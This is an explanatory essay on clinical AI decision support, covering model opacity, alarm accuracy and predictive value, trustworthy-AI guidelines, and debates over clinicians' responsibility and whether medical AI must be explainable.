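# Trustworthy AI in medicine: explainability, automation bias and the clinician's responsibility

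## Clinical decision support and the principle of trustworthy AI

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, such as a risk score, a suspected diagnosis or a proposed treatment. The clinician makes the decision. The simplest forms of this software are decades old. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer, has since added software that reads scans, classifies cells under a microscope and suggests diagnoses in ordinary prose.

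Governments, health agencies and researchers have written many guidelines for such software, mostly under the name of trustworthy AI, the principle that an AI system should be lawful, ethical and robust. Their requirements include human oversight, transparency and accountability. Many readers take these to mean that a clinician must remain responsible for every decision made with the software's help. Many authors then conclude that the software must be able to give reasons for its advice, because nobody can answer for advice they do not understand. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on what responsibility is and partly on how doctors respond to wrong advice from a computer.

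### Kinds of clinical decision support

The most familiar kind of clinical decision support is the rule-based alert. For example, a person writes a rule that the ordering software should show a warning when an order contains a penicillin-class drug and the patient's record lists a penicillin allergy. A doctor who orders amoxicillin for a patient with that allergy on record then sees the warning. Programmers can chain many such rules together. *The Question Medical AI Can't Answer*, an opinion article in Scientific American, describes MYCIN, a program that the physician and computer scientist Edward Shortliffe developed in the early 1970s to prescribe antibiotics for patients in intensive care. A user could ask MYCIN why it had recommended a drug, and the program would trace back through its calculation and display the steps.

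A statistical risk score turns a few facts about a patient into a probability or a risk category. Cardiologists use one called CHA₂DS₂-VASc for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. It adds up points for conditions that make a stroke more likely, such as high blood pressure (one point) and an earlier stroke (two points). A higher total means a higher risk, and the doctor considers it when deciding whether to prescribe a blood thinner. The choice of conditions is based on data about past patients, but anyone can add up the points by hand.

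Image classifiers take a picture and return a category. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved one that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes a classifier that picks out plasma cells in digitised smears of bone marrow. A key criterion for diagnosing multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, is that abnormal plasma cells descended from a single cell make up at least 10% of the marrow, so a handful of misclassified cells can move a patient across that threshold.

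Language models, the newest kind of clinical decision support, are programs trained on very large amounts of text to respond to written input. A clinician can type in a patient's symptoms, history and test results and receive a ranked list of possible diagnoses with reasoning for each. An alert or a score has a fixed set of possible outputs, whereas a language model will respond to almost any question, including ones that nobody has tested it on. Some of those questions are not about facts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that language models could list considerations such as a patient's values and quality of life, but that none could combine them into a defensible final judgement without referring the user back to human oversight.

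### What makes a model opaque

The allergy alert and the stroke score are interpretable models because they are simple enough for a person to follow the calculation. Most modern image classifiers and language models are not interpretable, because they are deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies and sums the results of the layer before. Training adjusts the multipliers, often many millions of them, until the outputs match a set of examples with known answers. No single multiplier stands for anything that a pathologist would recognise, such as the shape of a nucleus. A person could repeat the whole calculation and still be unable to say why the model classified one cell as a plasma cell but not its neighbour. A model is called opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

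Commercial secrecy is a separate obstacle. The article in Scientific American criticises companies for keeping their algorithms and code secret to protect intellectual property. Publishing the code would end the secrecy, but a deep neural network would remain just as hard to follow. The article also argues that developers could provide explanations, if they made it a priority, by tracking the algorithm and presenting the path it took to an answer. This was possible for MYCIN because it followed rules that people had written. In a deep network the path is arithmetic, which developers can already record in full, but the record does not help a doctor understand the answer. Researchers have therefore built separate methods that explain the output afterwards. One such post-hoc explanation is a heatmap that colours the regions of an image that most influenced the result.

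Opacity matters more when the software also hides the model's uncertainty. A classifier typically computes a probability for each category, but the software often displays only the most probable one. Gitau gives the example of a cell that the model rates 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be a precursor of another cell type. The screen shows only "plasma cell", so the haematologist doesn't see the near-tie, which they would want to know about. Displaying the probability helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases it rates at 70% turn out as predicted. Deep networks tend to be overconfident. Gitau prefers to have the model abstain below a set level of confidence and pass the case to an expert. He points out that showing which parts of an image influenced the model cannot make up for a misleading statement of confidence.

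### How often the alarms are right

A hypothetical model can illustrate the usual measures of accuracy. It screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 50 of them have. The model flags some of the patients, and a doctor signs every result, flagged or not.

| | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

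Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease for whom the model raises an alarm, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease for whom it raises no alarm, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Both measures assume we already know who is ill, but a doctor who sees an alarm has to judge whether it is right. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, measures how likely that is. Here it is 45 of 140, or about 32%, so about two in three alarms are false even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

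The reason is that healthy patients greatly outnumber sick ones, so a small error rate among the healthy produces more alarms than a high success rate among the sick. Writing prevalence for the share of patients who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With a prevalence of 5%, this gives 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or 0.32. In a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, 69% of the same model's alarms are right. In a population where only 10 in 1,000 have it, about 8% are right. A hospital that wants to know how far its doctors should trust an alarm therefore has to know how common the disease is among its own patients, as well as the manufacturer's figures.

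Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is even less informative. The model in the example gets 900 of 1,000 patients right, but a program that never raised an alarm would get 950 right while missing all 50 true cases. The same problem arises in classifying bone marrow cells. Plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells at a first assessment, so a classifier can score well by recognising the other cells and still do badly on the plasma cells, which decide the diagnosis. Averages can also conceal a weakness in one type of case. Gitau notes that a model could fail on plasmablastic cells, an unusual form most common in aggressive disease, without much effect on its overall score.

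All of these figures assume that we know which 50 patients are ill, but that knowledge often comes from experts who disagree. Experienced haematologists classify borderline plasma cells differently, and when developers settle the label by majority vote, the training data no longer show that the cell was borderline. A test result of 94% then means that the model agrees with the experts' majority view 94% of the time, which is useful to know but doesn't establish that the model is correct that often.

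The doctor's signature changes the numbers in the table only if the doctor sometimes disagrees with the model. To improve on the model's results, the doctor has to reject some of the 95 false alarms without rejecting the 45 true ones, and find some of the 5 missed patients among the 860 for whom the model gave no alarm. The second task is much harder to sustain, because a doctor who rechecked the patients without alarms would review an average of 172 to find one missed patient.

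### The principle of trustworthy AI

The phrase "trustworthy AI" became common in policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had appointed. The group presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a public consultation on a draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The guidelines apply to AI in general, from credit scoring to medicine, and have no legal force of their own.

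The group accepts several forms of human oversight. A human in the loop can intervene in each decision, a human on the loop helps design the system and monitors it in operation, and a human in command decides whether and when to use it at all. Only the first resembles a doctor who signs every result. For transparency, the group wants AI systems and their decisions explained in a way that suits the people concerned, and wants users to know the system's capabilities and limitations. Accountability covers mechanisms for assigning responsibility, audits of the algorithms and data, and redress for people who are harmed. The group does not name clinicians, and a hospital could meet the oversight requirement as worded by monitoring an AI system's results in bulk.

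The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on AI in health care in June 2021. *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (UN News, 2021) quotes the agency's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, as warning that AI, like any new technology, can cause harm. WHO set out six principles: protecting human autonomy; promoting well-being, safety and the public interest; ensuring transparency, explainability and intelligibility; fostering responsibility and accountability; ensuring inclusiveness and equity; and promoting AI that is responsive and sustainable. A document from ITU (2022), the United Nations' telecommunications agency, also endorses these principles. As the Asian Development Bank words it, autonomy means that humans should "remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions". The same principle requires valid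 informed consent from patients.

WHO followed this with guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle images and other kinds of data as well as text. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, the guidance added more than forty recommendations and warned that such models can encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its failure to flag a problem, without checking enough other evidence. This matters for the principle of autonomy because a doctor who always agrees with the model has only nominal control over the decision.

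A third source is a guideline for AI in healthcare developed by researchers. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) describes how a consortium that grew to 117 experts from 50 countries worked for two years towards the guideline through surveys, written comments and meetings. The BMJ, a medical journal, published the final version, *FUTURE-AI* (2025), in February 2025. Its six principles are fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability, whose initials spell FUTURE. The guideline lists 30 recommended practices under these principles and a general heading, and each practice passed the last vote with less than 5% disagreement.

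Several of the practices concern the clinician's role. The consortium calls human oversight essential and wants mechanisms that let people check the system's work and overrule its predictions when necessary. It also wants a log of both the AI's prediction and the clinical decision, so that an auditor can later see where the two differed. Lekadir and colleagues ask for a clear division of responsibility for AI-related errors among clinicians, healthcare centres, developers and manufacturers, with both individual and collective liability.

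The consortium wants developers to establish with users and experts whether a tool needs to be explainable. It considers explainability unnecessary for software that outlines an organ in an image, but critical for software that makes a diagnosis. If a tool offers explanations, developers should test whether they are correct and how they affect users. But the consortium gives this testing the weaker of its two grades, "recommended", even for tools on their way into clinics, while it grades most other practices for such tools "highly recommended".

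The rule that a clinician must make the final decision comes from combining the requirements; none of the three documents derives it directly from its principles. Oversight requires somebody who can reject the output, and accountability requires somebody who must justify the outcome and accept criticism for it. In a hospital, the treating clinician already has the authority to reject advice and a professional duty towards the patient, so both roles fall to the clinician, and transparency means providing enough information to fill them. Gitau explicitly concludes that the clinical expert should hold both the authority to decide and the accountability, and he quotes WHO as saying that "the final decision should remain with humans". Lawmakers have since turned part of this into binding duties of oversight. Still, the rule goes beyond its sources. The EU group would accept more distant oversight,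 WHO refers to humans rather than clinicians, and the FUTURE-AI consortium divides responsibility among four parties.

People who deal with these questions at work also seem to hold the clinician primarily responsible, but not solely. Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, surveyed 287 dentists, lawyers, forensic physicians and other people involved in healthcare in Romania. When asked who is responsible for malpractice involving AI, 77.4% named the treating clinician, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the healthcare institution; respondents could choose more than one answer. The researchers recruited through professional networks and mailing lists, so the percentages do not represent any wider population, but the ranking is plausible.

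### Physicians' use of AI

The fullest recent figures come from the United States. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% said they had brought at least one AI application into their practice, compared with 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives a higher figure, "over 80 percent", because it includes a further 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, so it measures awareness as much as use. The association also changed its list of applications and its answer options between surveys, which may account for some of the rise.

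Most of this use is for tasks other than diagnosis. The most common is summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. It is followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), documenting billing codes and visit notes (28%) and summarizing patients' charts (28%). Assistive diagnosis is at 17%, up from 12%. However, the line between these other tasks and decision support is not sharp. A chart summary is information about a particular patient, and a doctor who bases a decision on it without reading the chart is relying on decision support, however the software is labeled. A summary that omits an allergy can do as much harm as a wrong diagnosis.

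Other health systems may be well behind in their use of AI. According to *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, the UK's National Health Service uses AI largely in locally installed systems, and many tools are still being piloted or evaluated.

When the American Medical Association asked American physicians to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI, clear rules on liability ranked first on average, and 31% put them at the top. 27% reported no training in AI from any source, and only 11% of those with some training had received "a lot". Seven in ten were somewhat or very concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills by using AI, and doctors need those skills to notice when a model is wrong.

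Requiring a clinician to make the final decision assumes that clinicians can carry that responsibility. In the screening example, they would have to recognise enough of the 95 false alarms and the 5 misses for their signature to protect patients. Advocates of explainable AI also claim that explanations are what enable clinicians to do this. The Scientific American article compares the model with a colleague whom a doctor consults on a difficult case. The doctor can ask the colleague to explain the advice, and judge the advice by the answer. Lekadir and colleagues are more cautious, and warn that explanations can also make users more confident in a result than they should be.

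## What it means for a clinician to be responsible

Guidelines on trustworthy AI leave the clinician responsible, but responsibility takes several forms, and these can fall to different people. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes an imaginary misdiagnosis that helps to distinguish them. A radiologist suspects from a patient's X-ray that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign, with high confidence. The radiologist has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, treatment starts too late, and the patient dies. Without the AI, the radiologist would have acted on his suspicion.

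### Five senses of responsibility

Reading the X-ray was the radiologist's task. This kind of responsibility, called role responsibility, comes with the job and exists before anything goes wrong. The company that built the AI also had duties, but it had no duty to care for this patient.

Causal responsibility extends beyond the clinician. The patient might have lived if the radiologist had ordered a biopsy, if the developers had trained the model on more tumours of this kind, or if the hospital had never bought the model. All three contributed to the death, but that alone does not make any of them blameworthy.

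Epistemic responsibility is the duty to have good grounds for the beliefs one acts on, and a person can fulfil it and still be wrong. The radiologist came to believe that the tumour was benign, and the system's record and his own past mistakes gave him some grounds for that belief. Whether those grounds were good enough depends on details the story leaves out, such as whether anyone had tested the system on tumours like this one.

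Accountability means having to justify a decision and accept criticism or sanction for it. After the patient's death, the family will ask the radiologist why he didn't order a biopsy, and he owes them an answer even if he did nothing wrong. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. Nobody can fairly blame the driver, yet he owes the family an apology and an account of what happened. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase hidden behind it owes nobody an explanation. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener traces the difference to a prior duty, since drivers must guard against hitting people but people who open doors have no duty to guard against hidden vases. Doctors have a duty to guard against missed cancers, so the radiologist is in the same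 position as the driver.

Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, can fall on someone other than the clinician at fault. In many countries, a hospital must pay for its employees' negligence even if no manager saw the X-ray involved.

A policy that "the clinician remains responsible" can assign the radiologist the task and the duty to explain, because both belong to a role. But it can't give him good grounds for his belief or make him blameworthy if he wasn't already.

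### Control and knowledge

Most philosophical accounts hold a person morally responsible for an act only if he had enough control over it and knew enough about what he was doing. Lang and colleagues treat these two conditions as sufficient together, and add that a lack of control or knowledge excuses only people who are not at fault for it. A surgeon who operates while drunk is not excused by his poor control over the scalpel, because he is at fault for being drunk.

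Control is the easier condition to apply to an AI's advice. The act in question is the radiologist's decision whether to recommend a biopsy, and he controlled that even though he had no influence on what the model reported. The same is true of advice from a colleague. But formal authority to disagree isn't enough for control. The clinician also needs time to form a view, access to the evidence and a realistic alternative to following the advice. A heavy workload or the design of the software can take these away even when the clinician still has formal authority.

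The knowledge condition is more contentious because it is unclear how much doctors must know about the advice. On one view, they must know how the model reached its output. No doctor using an opaque model could then be responsible, which is the usual argument that responsibility requires explainability. On a less demanding view, doctors must know how often the model is wrong for patients like this one, and what would happen to this patient if it were wrong. They can learn this without following the model's calculation, provided that somebody has measured its error rate for such patients.

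Even a doctor who knows the error rate does not know which patient the next error will affect. Lang and colleagues call this the anticipatory gap. Every imperfect test has this gap, including ordinary blood tests, so the gap alone can't excuse the doctor. The greater danger is a hidden weakness like the one Gitau describes for plasmablastic cells. If a model is wrong for 3% of all patients but for 30% of those who take a certain drug, a doctor who knows only the first figure will trust it too much with patients who take that drug.

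A doctor is at fault for not knowing the second figure if the hospital has published it and she never looked at it. If the manufacturer never measured it, the manufacturer is at fault, and perhaps so is the hospital that bought the system without asking for it.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the conditions of responsibility. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). The paper starts from the ordinary rule that a machine's operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and its manufacturer is responsible if it is defective. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The rule works because the operator can learn from the specification what the machine will do, and so has control over it.

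Matthias argues that machine learning undermines this arrangement. A system that continues to learn after its release changes its own rules of operation, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. People are responsible only for what they can sufficiently predict and control. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for the system's errors, and there is no one else to hold responsible.

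One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy samples, intended for rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. A healthy patient who receives a cancer diagnosis may suffer badly from it, but Matthias thinks the programmer did the best he could and is not to blame. The example doesn't fit his argument well, because the program's limitations were known beforehand and he himself describes its use as society's decision to accept a risk for the sake of the benefits. The harm follows from a deliberate choice, and the people who made that choice can answer for it.

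Matthias also considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He calls this the trivial solution and dismisses it, because if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. Hospitals have since widely adopted it, because they use AI alongside experts as well as in their absence. But he also argues that a person can't supervise a machine that works too fast to follow or has information the supervisor lacks, and that argument still applies to these hospitals.

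The weakest part of the argument is its requirement that people be able to predict a machine's errors to be responsible for them. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as sufficient, because knowing that a machine is right 97% of the time does not rule out an error in a particular case. That standard would excuse too much. A hospital that assigns one nurse to forty patients can't know which of them will come to harm, but it is still responsible for that harm.

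Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which harm occurs but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. They point out that large organisations produced such gaps long before AI, because so many people contribute to each outcome. The moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from an opaque system. In the public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, for example because a private contractor wrote the software and won't disclose how it works. The active responsibility gap arises when the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

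The division matters because the remedies differ. A compensation fund would pay the patient's family, but they would still not know why the radiologist didn't order a biopsy. An explanation of the model's output might help him tell them.

Other philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover these cases, since people already assign it in complicated situations. *Diffused responsibility* repeats an example from this side of the debate, that owners answer for the damage their pets do even when they had no direct control over the animal. Ezio Di Nucci places responsibility with whoever chose to delegate the task to the machine. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that nobody may be culpable for some failures but deny that this is new. Bridges sometimes collapse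 even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates the risk if builders have kept it as low as possible.

These replies work for only some senses of responsibility. The pet owner example shows that a society can assign liability without control, but an owner who took every precaution pays for the damage without deserving blame. Di Nucci's view fits a doctor who delegates a whole task. The radiologist instead used the AI's output as evidence for his own decision, and Lang and colleagues doubt that a doctor who collaborates with an AI in this way bears all the blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that bridge engineers have established standards of reasonable care, whereas the standards for AI are still disputed. That seems right for now, but it is a reason to write the standards and doesn't show that the gap is permanent.

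*Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology, makes the common argument that because software lacks moral agency, ultimate responsibility stays with healthcare professionals and their institutions. The premise is sound, but it only rules out the software. It doesn't show how to divide responsibility among the people who remain, or that any of them is to blame. Lang and colleagues propose that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies each voluntarily accept a share of responsibility for harms even when they are not strictly to blame. This would give patients somebody to turn to without pretending that one person was at fault, but companies have good commercial reasons not to volunteer.

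### The moral crumple zone

In a responsibility gap, nobody is responsible. The opposite danger is that people will blame somebody who had little to do with the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them little practice. They made serious errors, and much of the public discussion focused on those.

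Always holding the clinician responsible can close a responsibility gap by creating a moral crumple zone. The patient's family then has somebody to blame, but the people who could have prevented the harm have less reason to do so next time. The legal version of this problem, which some writers call a liability sink, depends on how courts judge doctors. Moral responsibility depends on whether the clinician had the time, information and authority to catch the error.

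### Four cases

**Following wrong advice.** In Lang and colleagues' account, the radiologist had all three, so he meets the control condition. Whether he deserves blame depends on how often the system is right when it disagrees with him. He may not have known this, and he couldn't work it out from the system's overall accuracy. Suppose that when he suspects cancer and the system reports a benign tumour, the system is right nine times out of ten. He should then believe that the tumour is probably benign. But one in ten of these patients has cancer, and missing it is usually far worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so he should probably recommend the biopsy anyway. His belief would be reasonable, but not a decision to skip the biopsy. If the system were right 999 times out of 1,000, it would be hard to fault that decision either, and he would be accountable without being to blame.

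**Overriding right advice.** In the screening example, 95 of the 140 alarms are false, so a doctor who dismisses an alarm is usually right. If she dismisses one of the 45 true ones, she can't use the responsibility gap arguments as an excuse, because she saw the advice and rejected it on her own authority. Her mistake was still reasonable if she examined the patient and found a convincing harmless explanation. But she is to blame if she routinely dismisses most alarms without looking, even though the habit does no visible harm on most days.

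Doctors may lose a good deal of accuracy by overriding correct advice from an AI. The clinical reference service epocrates reports a comparison in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning on its own, while physicians who used it reached 76%. The scores don't show how often the physicians rejected a correct answer and how often they failed to ask the model the right question. Still, they are a reason to hold doctors to account for bad overrides. Doctors should also be held to account for bad agreement, because those who expect criticism only for overriding will soon stop doing it.

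At thirty seconds per scan, one doctor needs eight hours and twenty minutes for the 1,000 patients in the screening example. If she spends three minutes of that time on each of the 140 alarms, she has less than six seconds for each of the other 860 scans, which include those of the 5 missed patients. She can still reject any result, but she has no realistic chance of finding those five. *Owning Decisions*, an article on AI decision support, separates accountability from attributability, which concerns whether an action expresses something about the person who performed it. Signing off a scan after six seconds expresses very little of the doctor's own judgement about the patient.

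Most of the responsibility for a missed cancer therefore belongs to whoever set the pace of the doctor's work. Some of it stays with the doctor, because she knows that others take her signature to mean that a doctor has reviewed the scan. She can and should report that the workload makes proper review impossible. If the hospital ignores the report and blames her for the next missed cancer, she is in a moral crumple zone.

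Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, describe a hypothetical emergency department case. A 58-year-old woman arrives feeling unwell, lethargic and slightly confused. Triage software rates her risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as low, so staff delay a senior doctor's review to see patients with higher scores first. Hours later, before a senior doctor has seen her, she goes into septic shock. The model gave a lot of weight to a fast heart rate, but she had been taking a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart.

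The senior doctor may be in charge of the department, but she knew nothing about this patient and made no decision about her. Blaming the doctor would treat role responsibility as if it were control. Control lay with the people who had earlier let the score determine the order of review and chosen the threshold for low risk. They could have known that the software would miss some patients, though not that this woman would come to harm. They could also have limited the damage, for instance by sending every confused patient to a senior doctor regardless of the score. So there need not be a responsibility gap here, provided we look beyond the clinicians on duty.

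### Why keep clinicians responsible

These cases limit what clinicians can answer for, but there are good reasons to keep clinicians accountable within those limits. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School give some of these reasons in a commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. Their argument concerns the decisions that follow a diagnosis, because choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and there may be no single correct answer.

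An elderly man with atrial fibrillation may have a stroke score that favours a blood thinner, but he falls often, lives alone and fears a serious bleed more than a stroke. Parsons and Rodman point out that trials and guidelines reflect the populations studied, and that real patients often differ from those populations in their other illnesses, circumstances or goals. A good doctor may therefore depart from the technically correct answer. Parsons and Rodman think the clinician's lasting role is to own the risk of a choice made without certainty, and to answer for it afterwards.

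Parsons and Rodman also argue that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose, and that one who expects to see the patient again also thinks about preserving the relationship if things go badly. This is plausible, but accountability can also distort decisions. A doctor who fears criticism may order tests that protect the doctor more than the patient. Parsons and Rodman add that ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome. A radiologist with thirty seconds per scan has a stake but little time to reason. Their argument therefore supports clinicians' responsibility only where working conditions allow them to think.

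Professional duty provides another reason. *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (American College of Physicians, 2026) announces a position paper that sets out the College's position that AI should support doctors' judgement and their relationship with patients. Epocrates quotes the paper's appeal to a duty of service that "puts patient care above self-interest". On Kiener's account, the lorry driver is answerable and the person who broke the vase is not, because only the driver had a prior duty of this kind. A software company has duties to its customers and the public, but it hasn't promised to put the individual patient first.

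Patients also need somebody who can respond to their questions. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) draws on observations of breast cancer screening and of meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment. Clinicians there continually make their actions understandable to colleagues and the organisation. A good account suits the listener, and the speaker can reformulate it when the listener doesn't follow. Procter and colleagues expect clinicians to use any account an AI system produces as material for the one they have to give themselves. The clinician's own trustworthiness is at stake in that account, even when the material came from the system.

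After serious harm, the UK's legal duty of candour requires healthcare organisations to give the patient an account of what is known to have happened and to apologise. As Ibrahim and Hudson describe it, the duty does not require certainty. It applies to the organisation, while guidance from the General Medical Council, the UK's regulator of doctors, holds clinicians responsible for decisions they make with digital tools. In practice, a patient who wants to know why her treatment came late will often ask a doctor.

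The hospital in the sepsis example could tell the patient that software had rated her as low risk, that staff had delayed a senior review for that reason, and that her beta-blocker had kept down the heart rate on which the model relied. It could not explain why the model gave so little weight to her confusion, partly because the vendor refused to disclose how the model worked. Ibrahim and Hudson think a meaningful explanation should include the clinical features that drove the output, the reasoning in medical terms and the known error rates for patients like her. They describe the legal duty as covering only the known facts, so their further requirement is a moral one. Requiring the first two items assumes that a doctor can't properly answer for advice without knowing how the system arrived at it.

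## The argument that responsibility requires explainability

The idea that doctors can't answer for advice without knowing how a system arrived at it is central to the case for explainable AI. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The clinician must be responsible for the decision.
2. A person can be responsible only for a decision that he or she can justify.
3. Only someone who knows why an AI system gave its output can justify a decision that rests on that output.
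4. Explainable systems supply that knowledge.

Therefore, clinical decision support must be explainable.

The premises don't quite establish the conclusion, because premise 4 leaves open whether anything besides an explainable system could provide the knowledge. Defenders can fairly add that nothing else does, since nobody can follow how an opaque model reaches its output.

Some critics of the argument object that heatmaps and similar methods don't really tell doctors why a model gave its output. But if they are right, premises 1 to 3 rule out all opaque models, including those with heatmaps. Anyone who wants hospitals to keep using opaque models has to reject one of those premises.

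Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable. They recorded which publications supported this requirement and which opposed it, and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They quote both sides at length and conclude that the published arguments do not show that explainability is necessary when a clinician makes the decision.

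### The case for explanations

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) gives one of the fullest defences of this argument. The paper distinguishes a general explanation of how a system reaches its outputs, such as a ranking of the most important inputs, from an explanation of which of a patient's features produced a particular output. Doctors have a general explanation of a blood test, because they know which chemical reactions produce the reading, but they can't explain any individual result. Amann and colleagues think a general explanation may be enough for some uses of AI, depending on the risk, but that others require an explanation of each output, which doctors don't have for blood tests.

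One reason to ask more is that a model can do well in tests by relying on a feature with no medical meaning. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that seemed very good at identifying high-risk patients from their X-rays but did far worse elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its high-risk intensive care patients. An explanation that pointed to traces of the machine would have exposed the error before anyone tried the model elsewhere. Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help mostly with systematic errors like this one, and much less with random errors.

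Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe the computer scientist Andreas Holzinger's concept of causability, the degree to which an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding. Holzinger wants experts to be able to connect an explanation with what they already know and ask what would have happened if something had been different.

In a well-known example, a model that predicted the severity of pneumonia treated asthma as protective, because hospitals had given patients with asthma aggressive intensive care and many of them had done well. A doctor could learn from a list of features that asthma had lowered the predicted risk. But to decide where to send the patient, she needs to know what the risk would be without intensive care, and she could learn that only from a causal explanation.

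Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) focus on disagreement between a doctor and an algorithm. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review from 2025, points out that when two equally experienced doctors disagree, they can explain their reasoning to each other and may find the mistake. An opaque model gives the doctor no reasons to examine. *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) compares the doctor's situation to the "novice/two-expert problem", in which a layperson has to choose between experts who contradict each other.

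According to Amann and colleagues, Grote and Berens argue that doctors don't have enough grounds to defer to an opaque model, but may do so anyway to avoid answering for disagreeing with it. Doctors who practise this kind of defensive medicine are responsible in name only. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, also question whether AI can have a doctor's authority. They argue that this authority comes from the scientific method behind medical practice, and that medical AI uses a different method. This difference is a good reason to demand separate evidence of a model's accuracy, but the model's answers can still be correct.

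Other authors start from the doctor's epistemic responsibility. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* (2022) proposes that doctors who give a diagnosis should be able to trace the steps that led to it, or at least reconstruct them afterwards. If one of the steps is a model's output of "cancer", the doctor can name that output but can't trace how the model produced it.

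A further argument concerns patients' consent. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) repeats an example from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. An opaque model ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, puts removing both breasts first and lists the expected side effects. She will want to know why this is better than a smaller operation, and her doctor can't tell her. Amann and colleagues add that a model may be trained towards a goal the patient doesn't share. A model trained to maximise survival may rank treatments badly for a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering, and neither she nor her doctor will notice unless they can see what drives the ranking.

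In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) argues that explanations also affect how well treatment works. A patient who doesn't understand a frightening diagnosis may refuse to believe it, and one who doesn't understand the reason for a drug may stop taking it when the side effects begin. Chan therefore wants doctors to use opaque models only when a patient's state is so desperate that the possible benefits clearly outweigh the loss of an explanation, or when the doctor can confirm the output independently, as a writer can check a word that a spellchecker has underlined.

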